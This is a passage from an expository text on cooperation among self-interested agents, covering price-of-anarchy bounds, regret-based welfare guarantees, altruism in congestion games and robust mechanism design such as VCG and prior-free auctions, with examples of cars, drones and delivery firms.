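If a partner reacts differently to the same last *k* rounds at different times, and chance can't explain the difference, its memory is longer than *k* rounds. But no record of past behaviour can confirm that a partner's memory is limited to *k* rounds, because it might be counting rounds and change its behaviour only after 10,000. An inspector with access to a car's software could confirm the limit by checking what the program stores, but would have to check again after each update.

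A copy is easier to recognise. A partner who picks between two actions by coin toss has less than a one-in-a-million chance of matching a particular 20-move handshake. An impostor can still learn the sequence, which is one reason for the agent to keep monitoring its payoffs after the handshake.

Consistency is much harder to verify. It concerns how an agent would do with every possible partner, so good results with a thousand partners do not establish it. An observer also needs the agent's payoffs to calculate its regret, and these are private in the model. For software, a mathematical proof can replace testing, since several standard learning algorithms are known to keep external regret low. No such proof exists for people, and Loftin and colleagues think it unlikely that most real agents, including humans, learn in this way. They propose a weaker standard, which requires an agent only to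 do about as well as fictitious play would have done against the same moves, but the guarantee for imitate-then-commit relies on consistency.

An evaluator can estimate compatibility by sampling if the members of the population will disclose their payoffs. If 59 randomly chosen pairs all cooperate successfully, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of pairs in the population would fail. The agent must also know that its next partner comes from the same population. A hospital chooses its surgeons, so it can be fairly sure of this when it introduces an AI assistant. A carmaker can't control which vehicles its customers meet on the motorway, so it can't be sure of this unless a regulator requires every convoy system to pass the same test.

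## Price-of-anarchy bounds: welfare when everyone pursues their own payoff

Research on the price of anarchy studies how much welfare players can lose, in the worst game of a stated class, when each pursues its own payoff. The players need not share a convention, recognise each other or wish each other well. A carmaker, for example, can seldom check how the other cars on a motorway remember or learn, but it may be willing to assume that each car serves its own passengers.

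### Two links and two roads

Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999), in *Worst-case Equilibria*, proposed comparing the worst Nash equilibrium with the best outcome a central planner could arrange. Earlier work had used the best equilibrium, but players who reach it have in effect already coordinated, and Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou wanted to know how much worse the outcome could be with no coordination at all. They called their measure the coordination ratio. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, credit Papadimitriou with the name "price of anarchy".

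In the simplest example, two users each send one unit of traffic over either of two identical links, and the delay on a link equals the traffic on it. If both choose by coin toss, neither gains by changing strategy alone. They choose the same link half the time, so the busier link carries 3/2 units on average. A planner would give each user a separate link, for a load of 1. The price of anarchy is the ratio of these loads, 3/2, and Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proved that it is no higher with more users. If one link is faster, the ratio can reach about 1.62.

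The best-known example comes from the economist Arthur Pigou, who described it in 1920. Many drivers travel between the same two towns. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow road takes *x* hours when a fraction *x* of the drivers use it, so it never takes longer than the wide one. Everyone therefore uses the narrow road, and every journey takes an hour. If a planner sent a fraction *x* down the narrow road, the average journey would take

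$$x\cdot x+(1-x)\cdot 1$$

hours, which is lowest at *x* = 1/2. Half the drivers then need 30 minutes and the others an hour, for an average of 45 minutes. Lecture notes from Georgia Tech point out that the example has no other equilibrium, so its price of anarchy is 1 ÷ 3/4 = 4/3.

Roughgarden and Tardos proved that 4/3 is the worst possible factor in a road network of any size if delays grow linearly with traffic and each driver is a negligible part of it. If delays can grow nonlinearly, the factor can be arbitrarily large. Suppose the narrow road takes *x*¹⁰⁰ hours, so the trip is almost instantaneous until the road is nearly full. Selfish drivers still fill it and take an hour each, but moving about 5% of them to the wide road would cut the average to just over three minutes, a factor of about 18.

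An extra option can also make everyone worse off, an effect known as Braess's paradox. Suppose drivers can choose between two routes, each with one stretch that always takes an hour and one that takes *x* hours, where *x* is the fraction of drivers using it. The drivers split evenly, and each trip takes an hour and a half. If an instantaneous link connects the two variable stretches, every driver uses both, and each trip takes two hours.

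### Smooth games

Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, noticed that many proofs of such bounds rely on the same short argument. Let *s* be any outcome of a game and *s*\* the best one. Suppose each player in turn switches to its own part in *s*\* while everyone else stays with *s*. The game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every outcome *s*, the payoffs these lone switchers would get satisfy

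$$\sum_i u_i(s_i^{*},s_{-i})\;\ge\;\lambda\,W(s^{*})-\mu\,W(s)$$

where *u*ᵢ is player *i*'s payoff, *s*₋ᵢ stands for the other players' actions in *s*, and W is welfare. So when welfare is far below the best possible, some player must do well by switching alone. If *s* is a Nash equilibrium, the bound follows in three lines:

$$\begin{aligned}W(s)&=\sum_i u_i(s)\\&\ge\sum_i u_i(s_i^{*},s_{-i})\\&\ge\lambda\,W(s^{*})-\mu\,W(s)\end{aligned}$$

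The first line is the definition of welfare. The second holds because no player at an equilibrium can gain by switching alone. The third is the smoothness condition. Moving μW(*s*) to the left and dividing by 1 + μ gives

$$W(s)\ge\frac{\lambda}{1+\mu}\,W(s^{*})$$

For costs, the inequalities reverse and the last term has a plus sign. If μ is below 1, the total cost at an equilibrium is then at most λ/(1 − μ) times the lowest possible total cost.

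In an affine congestion game, finitely many players choose sets of roads or other resources, and the delay on each is a constant plus a multiple of the number of users. Take a road whose delay equals the number of users, with *z* users now and *y* in the best outcome. Each of the *y* players who might switch to it would face a delay of at most *z* + 1, for a total of at most *y*(*z* + 1). This is at most (5/3)*y*² + (1/3)*z*² for all whole numbers *y* and *z*. The road's total delay is *y*² in the best outcome and *z*² now, so summing over all roads shows that the game is smooth with λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3. The price of anarchy is therefore at most (5/3)/(2/3) = 5/2.

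A game with three drivers reaches this limit exactly. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, construct a family of such examples. Each driver has a main road and a side road, and can either take these two roads directly or detour over the other two drivers' main roads and the next driver's side road. If all go direct, each has a delay of 1 + 1 = 2, for a total of 6. If all take the detour, every main road has two users and every side road has one, so each driver's delay is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, for a total of 15. A driver who switches back to the direct route alone shares the main road with two others and the side road with one, for a delay of 3 + 2 = 5. No driver therefore gains by switching, even though the total delay is 15/6 = 5/2 times what it would be if all went direct.

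Valid utility games, such as firms deciding where to build facilities, involve payoffs instead of costs. An additional facility never reduces welfare, but it adds less the more facilities already exist. Each player's payoff is at least what its own facilities add to welfare, and the payoffs sum to at most total welfare, which may also include benefits to customers. These games are smooth with λ = μ = 1, so every equilibrium has at least half of the best possible welfare. To see why, imagine adding everyone's facilities from the best outcome, *s*\*, to those in the current outcome, *s*, one player at a time. Welfare rises by at least W(*s*\*) − W(*s*). Each player would add at least as much by switching alone as it does in this sequence, because of diminishing returns.

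Suppose two drones can search two fields, each worth 1. The first drone can search either field, while the second can only search field 1 or stay on the ground. Each drone's payoff is what it adds to the total value searched. If the first searches field 1 and the second stays on the ground, neither can raise its payoff by changing its action alone. The total is then 1 out of a possible 2.

### Players who never settle

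Real players may never reach an equilibrium. Roughgarden gives an example with four players who each choose one of six machines, where a player's cost is the number of users on its machine. In every round the players occupy either the three odd-numbered machines or the three even-numbered ones, with two players sharing one machine and the other two alone. If they cycle through all these arrangements, each player's average cost is 1.5. A player who always chose machine 1 would find it empty in half the rounds and with one other user on average in the rest, so its average cost would also be 1.5. No player has any external regret, although the players never settle and their total cost is 6 per round when 4 was possible.

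The three-line proof still works for such players, because the smoothness condition holds for every outcome and not only for equilibria. The only line that uses the equilibrium is the second, and it needs a correction for each player's regret. Let *s*ᵗ be the outcome in round *t*, and let *R*ᵢ be how much more player *i* would have earned per round, on average over *T* rounds, by always playing its part in *s*\* against the others' actual moves:

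$$R_i=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_i(s_i^{*},s_{-i}^{t})-u_i(s^{t})\big]$$

Averaging the three lines over all rounds then gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}W(s^{t})\;\ge\;\frac{\lambda}{1+\mu}\,W(s^{*})-\frac{1}{1+\mu}\sum_i R_i$$

A player's external regret per round is at least *R*ᵢ, because it is measured against the best fixed action. If everyone's external regret goes to zero over time, average welfare therefore reaches at least the fraction λ/(1 + μ) guaranteed at an equilibrium.

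This result comes close to what the candidate definition requires. The class of games contains every game that is smooth with the given λ and μ, and the class of partners contains everyone with low external regret (Loftin and colleagues call such partners consistent). The agent doesn't need to know the other players' payoffs, the best outcome, or even λ and μ.

Learning also doesn't take extremely long. In *Learning in Games*, Foster, Li and colleagues (2016) analyse Hedge, a standard algorithm that gradually shifts probability towards actions that would have done well. Suppose ten players with ten actions each use Hedge in an affine congestion game, with individual costs between 0 and 1. With one suitable setting of the algorithm, their formula shows that the players' total cost, averaged over 1,000 rounds, is at most 2.94 times the lowest possible total plus 0.41. Over 10,000 rounds, the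 added 0.41 falls to 0.04.

Experience with similar games can shorten learning further. *Meta-Learning in Games* (Harris, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2023) studies learners that start each new game from strategies based on earlier ones. On a series of poker endgames, this often cut solving time by an order of magnitude.

### One agent's share of the loss

The formula with regret terms has a separate term for each agent. Suppose ten agents play a valid utility game in which the best possible welfare is 100. If no agent has any regret, they are guaranteed a welfare of at least 50. If only our agent has regret, averaging 4, the guarantee drops by 4/2 to 48. Our agent's regret lowers the guarantee by 2 whatever the other nine do. In an affine congestion game, each minute of an agent's average regret raises the limit on total delay by a minute and a half. A developer can promise to keep its own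 agent's term small without knowing who the partners are, because standard algorithms achieve low external regret against any sequence of moves.

But this is a share of the loss that the guarantee allows, and the actual loss may have a different cause. In the drone example, both drones have zero regret, yet they lose half the welfare. The formula assigns none of this loss to either drone, although the first drone could have searched field 2 without lowering its own payoff.

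The difference between regret and harm is even clearer in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Players who eliminate their external regret end up defecting, while an agent that keeps cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner has high external regret.

Using *R*ᵢ in place of external regret doesn't solve the problem. *R*ᵢ compares the agent's payoff with what it would have got by playing its part in the best outcome, which is to cooperate, so a cooperating agent correctly has no regret. But suppose the players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. An agent that defects against a constant cooperator then has an *R*ᵢ of 3 − 4 = −1, so the formula credits it for a move that lowered welfare from 6 to 4.

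### When the worst equilibrium is very bad

Smoothness is a demanding condition, and coordination games show how poor the welfare guarantee can be when smoothness holds only weakly. Suppose two players each get 1 if both choose A, *k* if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. Both choosing A is an equilibrium, with only 1/*k* of the best welfare. If the players can randomise, another equilibrium achieves slightly less, 1/(*k* + 1), which is below 1% when *k* = 100. The guarantee is zero for a class that contains these games for every *k*.

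The guarantee is also weak in the radio game that Loftin and Oliehoek used for their impossibility theorem. Two players who each choose among ten channels uniformly at random have no external regret, because every channel has the same expected payoff, but they pick the same channel only a tenth of the time.

In Bach or Stravinsky, the highest fraction of optimal welfare that a smoothness argument can guarantee is 1/4, with λ = μ = 1/3, although the worst equilibrium achieves 4/9. Roughgarden gives other games where the method can't prove a tight bound. In some models of network formation, players build links and incur an infinite cost if the network is disconnected. One player switching alone to the optimal plan can disconnect it, so no finite λ and μ satisfy the smoothness condition, even though other proofs give useful bounds for the equilibria.

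The price of stability compares the best equilibrium with the best possible welfare. In the lecture slides *The Price of Anarchy and Stability*, Roth (2025) describes the price of anarchy as how bad things can get and the price of stability as how bad they must get.

| One round of | Worst equilibrium | Best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach or Stravinsky** | 4/9 | 1 |
| **Coordination game worth 1 or *k*** | 1/(*k* + 1) | 1 |
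| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The gap between the columns is the most that selfish players could gain from a good convention. In the first two games, a navigation service could recommend the better equilibrium, and everyone would have a reason to follow the advice if they expected the others to. Strangers have no such adviser, so the price of anarchy is more relevant to them. The Prisoner's Dilemma has no gap, so advice is useless unless the players meet repeatedly or something changes their payoffs.

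### Altruists can do worse

It seems natural to expect better guarantees from players who care about each other. Chen and colleagues tested this with players who minimise a weighted average of their own cost and everyone's total cost, where the total has weight α. A player with α = 0 is selfish and one with α = 1 cares only about the total. In affine congestion games, the price of anarchy for players who all have the same α is

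$$\frac{5+4\alpha}{2+\alpha}$$

a bound first proved by Caragiannis and colleagues for equilibria without randomisation. It rises from 5/2 for selfish players to 9/3 = 3 for complete altruists.

The example of the three drivers shows how this can happen if the delay on each main road is doubled, to twice its number of users. If all drivers go direct, each has a delay of 2 + 1 = 3, and the total is 9. If all take the detour, each has a delay of 4 + 4 + 1 = 9, and the total is 27. If one altruist then switched back to the direct route, total delay would fall by 6 on each of the detour's two main roads and by 1 on its side road, a saving of 13. But the direct route's main road would go from two users to three, raising its total delay from 8 to 18, and its side road would go from one user to two, raising its total from 1 to 4. The added delay is also 13, so the altruist has no reason to move.

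Selfish drivers would escape this trap. A driver who switched back to the direct route alone would have a delay of 6 + 2 = 8 instead of 9. The direct route is better for a selfish driver whatever the others do, so three selfish drivers end up with the optimal total of 9. Three altruists may be stuck at 27 because each counts the harm it would do by switching first.

The effect is stronger when players share fixed costs. Suppose ten households all subscribe to a service that costs 20 in total, when another service could supply all of them for 1. A selfish household pays 2 now and would pay 1 by switching alone, so it leaves. A household with α = 1/2 also counts the increase in the total bill from 20 to 21, since the others would still need the old service. Its own saving of 1 and the increase of 1 balance, so it stays. For *n* players with the same α, the price of anarchy in such games is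 *n*/(1 − α).

The best equilibrium shows the opposite trend. The figures below come from the formulas of Chen and colleagues, and those for the best equilibrium are upper limits.

| | Selfish (α = 0) | Half altruistic (α = 1/2) | Altruistic (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Congestion, worst equilibrium** | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| **Congestion, best equilibrium** | 2 | 1.33 | 1 |
| **Ten players sharing costs, worst** | 10 | 20 | no limit |
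| **Ten players sharing costs, best** | 2.93 | 1.96 | 1 |

Altruism therefore makes good outcomes more stable, but it can make bad ones more stable too. An agent that maximises welfare while taking its partners' moves as given is not necessarily a competent cooperator, because it also needs a way to get several players to move together.

Altruism does help in some games. If each player chooses one of several parallel roads and nobody randomises, the price of anarchy falls from 4/3 to 1 as α rises. In Pigou's example, a driver who counts the delay imposed on others treats the narrow road's delay as 2*x* instead of *x*. The narrow road then seems as slow as the wide one once half the drivers use it, which is the optimal split.

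Tolls equal to the delay each driver causes have the same effect. But Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2019), in *When Smoothness is Not Enough*, found that these tolls work perfectly when each driver is a negligible part of the traffic, but make the price of anarchy worse than it would be with no toll when the number of drivers is limited.

### Malicious partners and newcomers

A partner may accept a large regret in order to harm others. In the formula, this regret counts like anyone else's and lowers the guarantee. In 2006, Moscibroda and colleagues introduced a separate measure, the price of malice, for the damage that malicious players do when the others are selfish.

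Valid utility games are an exception. Chen and colleagues describe a 2008 result by Blum and colleagues, who found that the guarantee of one half still holds when players who behave arbitrarily are added. An extra facility never reduces welfare in these games, so an arbitrary player can waste its own resources but can't destroy anyone else's. The proof can then sum over the well-behaved players only, who are guaranteed half of what they could have achieved by themselves. Chen and colleagues add that the guarantee would be no higher if the arbitrary players were altruists.

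The same reasoning yields a guarantee for a single agent with low regret, even if every partner behaves arbitrarily. The agent's average payoff is at least what any fixed action would have added to the partners' facilities, minus its regret. Welfare is at least as large as the agent's payoff, and also at least as large as the value of the partners' facilities alone. Adding these two facts gives

$$2\,\overline{W}\;\ge\;\max_a\overline{W}(a)-R$$

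where W̄ is average welfare, W̄(*a*) is what it would have been if the agent had always played *a* against the same moves by its partners, and *R* is the agent's average external regret. The agent secures at least half of the best welfare that a fixed action could have brought about, less half of its regret.

This doesn't contradict Loftin and Oliehoek's impossibility theorem, because the benchmark here doesn't account for how the partners would have reacted to a different action. The class of games also excludes their radio game, in which a player's choice has no value until the other player matches it. The result is still useful for tasks such as searching fields, where one agent's work has value without the other's.

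Partners may also change during the game. In a model that Lykouris and colleagues introduced in 2016, each player leaves with a fixed probability in every round, and a newcomer with different costs and options takes its place. A fixed action is then a poor benchmark, because one arrival may change everyone else's best action. The players instead need low regret against a sequence of actions that changes occasionally. Foster and colleagues show that each change in the sequence adds as much to the bound on a player's regret as starting over would. If the best sequence changes five times in 1,000 rounds for each of the ten players in the earlier example, the additional cost rises from 0.41 to about 2.4.

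Lykouris and colleagues showed that players can keep average welfare close to the optimum if turnover among them is slow enough. Foster and colleagues extended this result to faster turnover and a wider range of learning algorithms. When cars meet only once on a motorway, the population probably changes too fast for them to learn this way within a single trip.

### How fragile the worst cases are

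In any game that reaches the bound, the second line of the three-line proof must be an equality, so every player is indifferent between staying and switching to its part in the best outcome. For example, each of the three drivers on the detour has a delay of 5 either way. Seaton and Brown pointed this out in a 2023 paper, *On the Intrinsic Fragility of the Price of Anarchy*.

Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, measure how firmly players prefer the worst equilibrium by a stability margin *S*. It is the total extra cost that the players would incur by switching one at a time to their parts in the best outcome, divided by the total cost at the equilibrium. Putting this margin into the second line of the proof for costs lowers the limit to

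$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\mu+S}$$

In affine congestion games, a margin of 0.1 reduces the factor from 2.5 to 2.17, and a margin of 0.5 reduces it to 1.43. So an equilibrium in these games can't be far from the optimum if players strongly prefer not to deviate from it. Hill and colleagues obtain tighter bounds for some games and show that players are still indifferent in the worst cases when there are tolls.

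A tiny change in payoffs can therefore break a worst-case equilibrium. If field 2 is worth 1.01 instead of 1, the first drone prefers it, the second drone then has a reason to search field 1, and together they obtain the full value of both fields. *The Price of Anarchy is Fragile in Single-Selection Coverage Games* (2021) proves a similar result for a class of games in which some agents are compromised. An agent's designer can also break such an equilibrium without changing any payoffs, by having the agent break ties in favour of the better joint outcome.

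However, tie-breaking doesn't help in the coordination game worth 1 or *k*. A player who alone abandons the poor equilibrium goes from 1 to nothing, so that equilibrium is firmly stable. The worst cases in traffic and search games are fragile, which is a reason to worry less about them, but that reason doesn't apply to strangers who follow a bad convention.

Wesley and Brown (2026), in *Toward Understanding the Value of Anarchy*, used simulations to measure how often bad equilibria occur. They generated 18,000 random problems in which two to six agents each choose one of several resources. Welfare is the total value of the resources that at least one agent has chosen, and an agent's payoff is what it adds to this total, so the guarantee of one half applies. The worst equilibrium averaged 95.2% of the best possible welfare and was never below 51.5%. When the agents took turns choosing their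 best responses, they reached 98.5% on average, slightly more than the 98.1% average over all equilibria.

Many of these problems were easy, for example because there were more agents than resources. In the 9,647 problems whose equilibria differed in welfare, the worst equilibrium averaged 91.1% and best-response play averaged 97.2%. Both figures are still far above one half, but the games were drawn at random, and the researchers had aligned the payoffs with welfare. Games that people or companies design may be quite different. Kleer and Schäfer (2023), in *Topological Bounds on the Price of Anarchy of Clustering Games on Networks*, likewise found that bounds for coordination games on random networks can differ greatly from the worst-case bounds.

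Larger populations may also help. Anagnostides and Sandholm (2025), in *On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria*, note that under natural conditions equilibria approach full efficiency as the number of players grows, roughly because each player has less influence on the outcome. But a large population doesn't guarantee efficiency, since Pigou's example assumes infinitely many drivers and total travel time at equilibrium is still a third above the optimum.

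Wesley and Brown also prevented some agents from seeing others, and had each agent assume that those it couldn't see were doing nothing. In about 3.9% of some 270,000 such problems, the worst result was half of the best welfare or less. Some problems no longer had any equilibrium. In one example, three agents can each take a resource worth 1 or one worth 0.01, and each sees only one of the others, in a ring. Each takes whichever resource the agent it sees has left, so they never stop switching. Wesley and Brown give such a game a worst-equilibrium score of zero because it has no equilibrium, although the three agents cover both resources at every step of the cycle.

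## Robust and prior-free mechanism design: rules that work whoever takes part

A price-of-anarchy bound is a limit on the harm that selfish players can do under given rules. In mechanism design, a designer chooses the rules without knowing how much each outcome is worth to each participant. These rules, called a mechanism, set what the participants may do and what happens as a result. Auctions, voting procedures, and protocols for deciding which car goes first at a junction are all mechanisms.

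The candidate definition gives an agent a score for its worst result over games and partners. A mechanism *M* can have a score of the same form:

$$C(M)=\min_{v\in\mathcal{V}}\frac{W(M,v)}{B(v)}$$

Here *v* is the list of participants' private values, 𝒱 is the class of lists the guarantee covers, W is the welfare that results when participants pursue their own interests under *M*, and B is the benchmark.

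### The Wilson doctrine

A mechanism may look excellent just because its designer assumed too much. *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting* (Carroll, 2018) describes a seller offering an item to two buyers. Half the time the buyers' values for the item are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and half the time they are the same random number. The higher bidder pays their full bid. Each buyer must also accept a side bet that pays the buyer 1 if the two bids are equal and costs the buyer 1 if they differ. An honest buyer wins this bet half the time, while a dishonest one always loses it. Both therefore bid honestly, and the seller captures the item's full value.

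The scheme fails if the designer has the odds slightly wrong. If the buyers share a value only 40% of the time, an honest buyer loses 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per bet on average and would rather not take part.

The Wilson doctrine, named after Robert Wilson, is the principle that mechanisms should not depend on such details. In 1987 Wilson warned against relying too heavily on assumptions about what all the players know. Carroll points out that this warning differs slightly from the doctrine, and reports that Wilson agrees with the doctrine in spirit but is surprised to get credit for it.

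### Why honesty pays in a second-price auction

Suppose three delivery firms want the same charging bay. The bay is worth 10 euros to the first, 20 to the second and 30 to the third. Each submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If each firm bids what the bay is worth to it, the third firm wins, pays 20 euros and gains 10. Total welfare, including the owner's revenue, is 30 euros, the highest possible.

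Honest bidding is best for each firm whatever the others do. Let *h* be the highest bid among a firm's rivals, and *v* what the bay is worth to the firm. The firm can't change *h*, which is the price it pays if it wins. If *h* is below *v*, any bid above *h* wins and brings the same gain, *v* − *h*. If *h* is above *v*, winning brings a loss. So a bid of *v* wins if winning is profitable and otherwise avoids a loss. Economists call such a strategy dominant. The firm doesn't have to guess its rivals' values, beliefs or intelligence.

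In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so the third firm would like to bid just over 20 but has to guess that figure. If it guesses wrong, the bay can go to a firm that values it less. *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (Hartline, 2026) shows that every equilibrium of this auction still achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best expected welfare.

The second-price guarantee of 100% applies only when participants use their dominant strategies, and the auction also has equilibria with low welfare. If the firm with a value of 10 bids 100 and the others bid nothing, neither rival can gain by changing its bid, because winning would cost 100. Welfare is then 10 out of a possible 30. Syrgkanis and Tardos (2012), in *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms*, therefore prove welfare guarantees for equilibria of this auction under the assumption that nobody bids above their value.

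### The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism extends the second-price auction to any choice among outcomes. Participants report what each outcome is worth to them. The mechanism selects the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each participant the amount by which their presence reduces the others' welfare.

Suppose three cars in a convoy must choose a speed. Driving fast is worth 6 cents to car 1 and nothing to the others. Driving slowly is worth 3 cents to car 2, 4 cents to car 3 and nothing to car 1. Driving slowly has the higher total value, 7 cents against 6, so the convoy drives slowly. Without car 2 it would have driven fast, and the other two cars would have got 6 cents in total instead of 4, so car 2 pays the difference, 2 cents. By the same reasoning, car 3 pays 6 − 3 = 3 cents. Car 1 doesn't change the outcome, so it pays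 nothing.

A participant's payoff is its value for the selected outcome *x* minus this charge:

$$v_i(x)+\sum_{j\neq i}b_j(x)-\max_{x'}\sum_{j\neq i}b_j(x')$$

where *v*ᵢ is the participant's true value and *b*ⱼ is what participant *j* reports. The last term is the best total the others could have had without participant *i*, which *i* can't influence. The mechanism selects *x* to maximise the total of all reports. If *i* is honest, that total is exactly the first two terms, so no lie can increase its payoff.

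VCG therefore scores 1 for every possible list of private values, and its rules don't depend on how likely each list is. Hartline notes that welfare is unusual because, for most other objectives, the best mechanism depends on the distribution of values.

One of the guarantee's limits concerns who receives the 5 cents. If a road authority keeps them and the evaluator counts only the cars' welfare, the result is 2 out of 7. A simple majority vote without payments would have given the cars all 7.

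Collusion can do more damage. Suppose driving fast is worth 100 to car 1, and cars 2 and 3 each claim that driving slowly is worth 101 to them. The convoy drives slowly, and neither liar pays anything, because the other's claim alone would have produced the same outcome. Welfare is 7 out of 100. Carroll describes a 2006 construction by Che and Kim that adjusts the payments to make mechanisms resistant to many kinds of collusion. But it requires the designer and all participants to share the same correct probabilities, an assumption that designers should avoid under the Wilson doctrine.

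Participants can also make mistakes. If the firm with a value of 10 types an extra zero in its bid, it wins the charging bay, pays 30, and lowers welfare from 30 to 10. Eliaz proposed in 2002 that mechanisms should still produce good outcomes when up to a given number of participants behave unpredictably. Another approach is to make the best strategy easier to see. In an ascending auction, the price rises until one bidder is left, and each bidder only has to drop out when the price passes its value. Li showed in 2017 that honest behaviour is "obviously" dominant in this auction but not in the sealed-bid version, although standard theory treats the two as equivalent.

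Bidding your true value can stop being the best strategy when several auctions run at once. A firm that needs one charging bay, worth 10 to it, might bid 10 in each of two second-price auctions. If the highest rival bid in each is 6, it wins both and pays 12. Syrgkanis and Tardos show that mechanisms satisfying a version of the smoothness condition keep their welfare guarantees when they run simultaneously. With any number of simultaneous first-price auctions, equilibrium welfare is still guaranteed to be at least about 63% of the best possible, provided that winning one item doesn't make another more valuable.

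### Degrees of ignorance

Designers who care about revenue or have to balance a budget can't rely on VCG. They have to decide how much to assume about the participants.

| Approach | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|
| **Robust to beliefs** | Everything participants might believe about each other |
| **Worst-case design** | Every environment consistent with a few known facts |
| **Prior-independent** | Every probability distribution of values in a broad class |
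| **Prior-free** | Every list of values, with no distribution assumed |

Dominant strategies protect a mechanism against all beliefs, but a designer may not need them to get that protection. Bergemann and Morris (2005) showed in *Robust mechanism design* that if the designer wants one particular outcome for each combination of preferences, or can use payments without restriction, a rule that works for all beliefs must also give each participant a strategy that is best whatever the others know. This need not be true if, for instance, payments have to balance.

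Carroll adapts one of their examples, in which one person picks a pair of options and another then picks one option from that pair. The first person's choice depends on a guess about the second person's preferences. The outcome is acceptable to the designer whether the guess is right or wrong, although no mechanism with dominant strategies can ensure this. Similarly, a cooperation score can allow for partners with all sorts of beliefs without assuming that each has one strategy that is always best.

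In worst-case design, the designer knows some facts about the environment and chooses the rule that guarantees the best result given those facts. In Carroll's 2015 model, an employer knows one way for a worker to do a job, which yields 100 on average and costs the worker 25 in effort. The worker may know other methods. Suppose the employer pays half of whatever the worker produces. The known method then leaves the worker with 50 − 25 = 25, so the worker will switch only to a method that also leaves at least 25 after effort. The worker's half of the output must therefore average at least 25, and so must the employer's half. Carroll proved that no contract guarantees the employer more than the best fixed share does, which in this case is one half.

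The guarantee requires that one of the worker's options is known and that the worker acts in their own interest. These assumptions are much weaker than a limit on a partner's memory, and they may be a good way to model partners whose full abilities nobody knows.

### What a seller can guarantee

Prior-free design makes the choice between maximin, minimax regret and the ratio rule a practical one. In an example from Hartline, a seller offers one item to a buyer and knows only that the buyer's value lies between 1 and some upper limit. With a limit of 100, the best pricing rule under each criterion performs as follows:

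| What the seller optimises | Lowest revenue | Lowest ratio | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lowest revenue** | 1 | 0.01 | 99 |
| **Lowest ratio** | 0.18 | 0.18 | 82 |
| **Largest regret** | 0 | 0 | 37 |

A seller who maximises the lowest revenue always charges 1, even if the buyer would have paid 100. A seller who minimises the largest regret picks a random price between 37 and 100, and so never sells to a buyer with a value below 37. The ratio rule draws the price at random from the whole range so that expected revenue is 18% of the buyer's value, whatever that value is.

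Hartline prefers the ratio when the same mechanism has to work for both small and large sums. To answer the objection that a ratio depends on where zero lies, he measures from the status quo, such as no sale or no trade. Knowing less still lowers the guarantee under the ratio rule, and it falls to about 7% if the upper limit is a million.

Suppose a seller has seen what one earlier buyer, from the same population, was willing to pay, and charges the next buyer that amount. On average, this price earns at least half of what the best price would earn, if the distribution of buyers' willingness to pay is regular, a common technical condition. Dhangwatnotai, Roughgarden and Yan (2015), in *Revenue maximization with a single sample*, developed auctions from this idea by running VCG with minimum prices picked at random from the bids.

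*Are Two (Samples) Really Better Than One?* (2018) gives their short proof, which uses a curve showing the expected revenue from serving each fraction of buyers, from 0 to 1. A randomly sampled price is equally likely to serve any fraction, so its expected revenue is the area under the curve. Regularity means that the curve bends downwards throughout, so it lies on or above a triangle with a base of 1 and the same peak. The triangle's area is half the height of the peak, so a sampled price earns on average at least half as much as the best price. For values spread evenly between 0 and 100, the best price is 50 and earns 25 on average, while a sampled price earns 16.7, or two-thirds as much.

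Adding a bidder can replace the sample. Bulow and Klemperer proved in 1996 that a second-price auction with one extra bidder earns at least as much on average as the best auction tailored to the distribution earns without that bidder, as *Strengthening Bulow-Klemperer-Style Results for Multi-Unit Auctions* (2026) recounts. This result also requires a regular distribution, with all bidders' values drawn from it independently.

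### How to choose a benchmark: the 2.42 result

Suppose a company sells software that costs nothing to copy, and each buyer wants one copy. In *Optimal Competitive Auctions*, Chen, Gravin and Lu (2014) look for a truthful auction, one where honest bidding is a dominant strategy, that earns a good share of a benchmark for every possible list of bids. In a truthful auction, each buyer's price can depend only on the other buyers' bids.

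The revenue from the best single price is too demanding a benchmark for a truthful auction. If one buyer would pay a million and the rest would pay 1, the best price is a million, but a truthful auction can't reliably find it because it can't be inferred from the other buyers' bids. Goldberg and colleagues therefore used the revenue from the best single price that sells at least two copies. For bids of 10, 6, 5 and 1, that price is 5, which three buyers accept, so the benchmark is 15.

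Goldberg and colleagues also proved a limit on what any truthful auction can achieve. Suppose each buyer's value exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*, for every *x* of at least 1. A price of 10 then sells a tenth of the time, so it earns 1 on average, and every other price of at least 1 has the same average revenue. No truthful auction can average more than 1 per buyer. With two buyers, the benchmark is twice the lower value, which averages 4, while the auction averages at most 2. For some pair of values, the benchmark must therefore be at least twice the auction's revenue. A second-price auction for a single copy achieves exactly this ratio, because it earns the lower bid.

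The limit rises towards about 2.42 as the number of buyers grows. The best known auction had a ratio of 3.12 until Chen, Gravin and Lu proved that, for every number of buyers, some truthful auction reaches the limit. Their theorem doesn't describe the auction explicitly.

They also solved the problem for another benchmark, the highest revenue from auctioning a fixed number of copies to the highest bidders at the highest losing bid. Its limiting ratio is *e* − 1, or about 1.72, which sounds much better than 2.42. For four buyers, the ratios are 1.37 and 2.24, but the difference in guaranteed revenue is less clear:

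| Bids | Best price selling two or more | Revenue guaranteed | Best fixed supply | Revenue guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10, 6, 5, 1** | 15 | 6.70 | 10 | 7.30 |
| **10, 10, 1, 1** | 20 | 8.93 | 10 | 7.30 |

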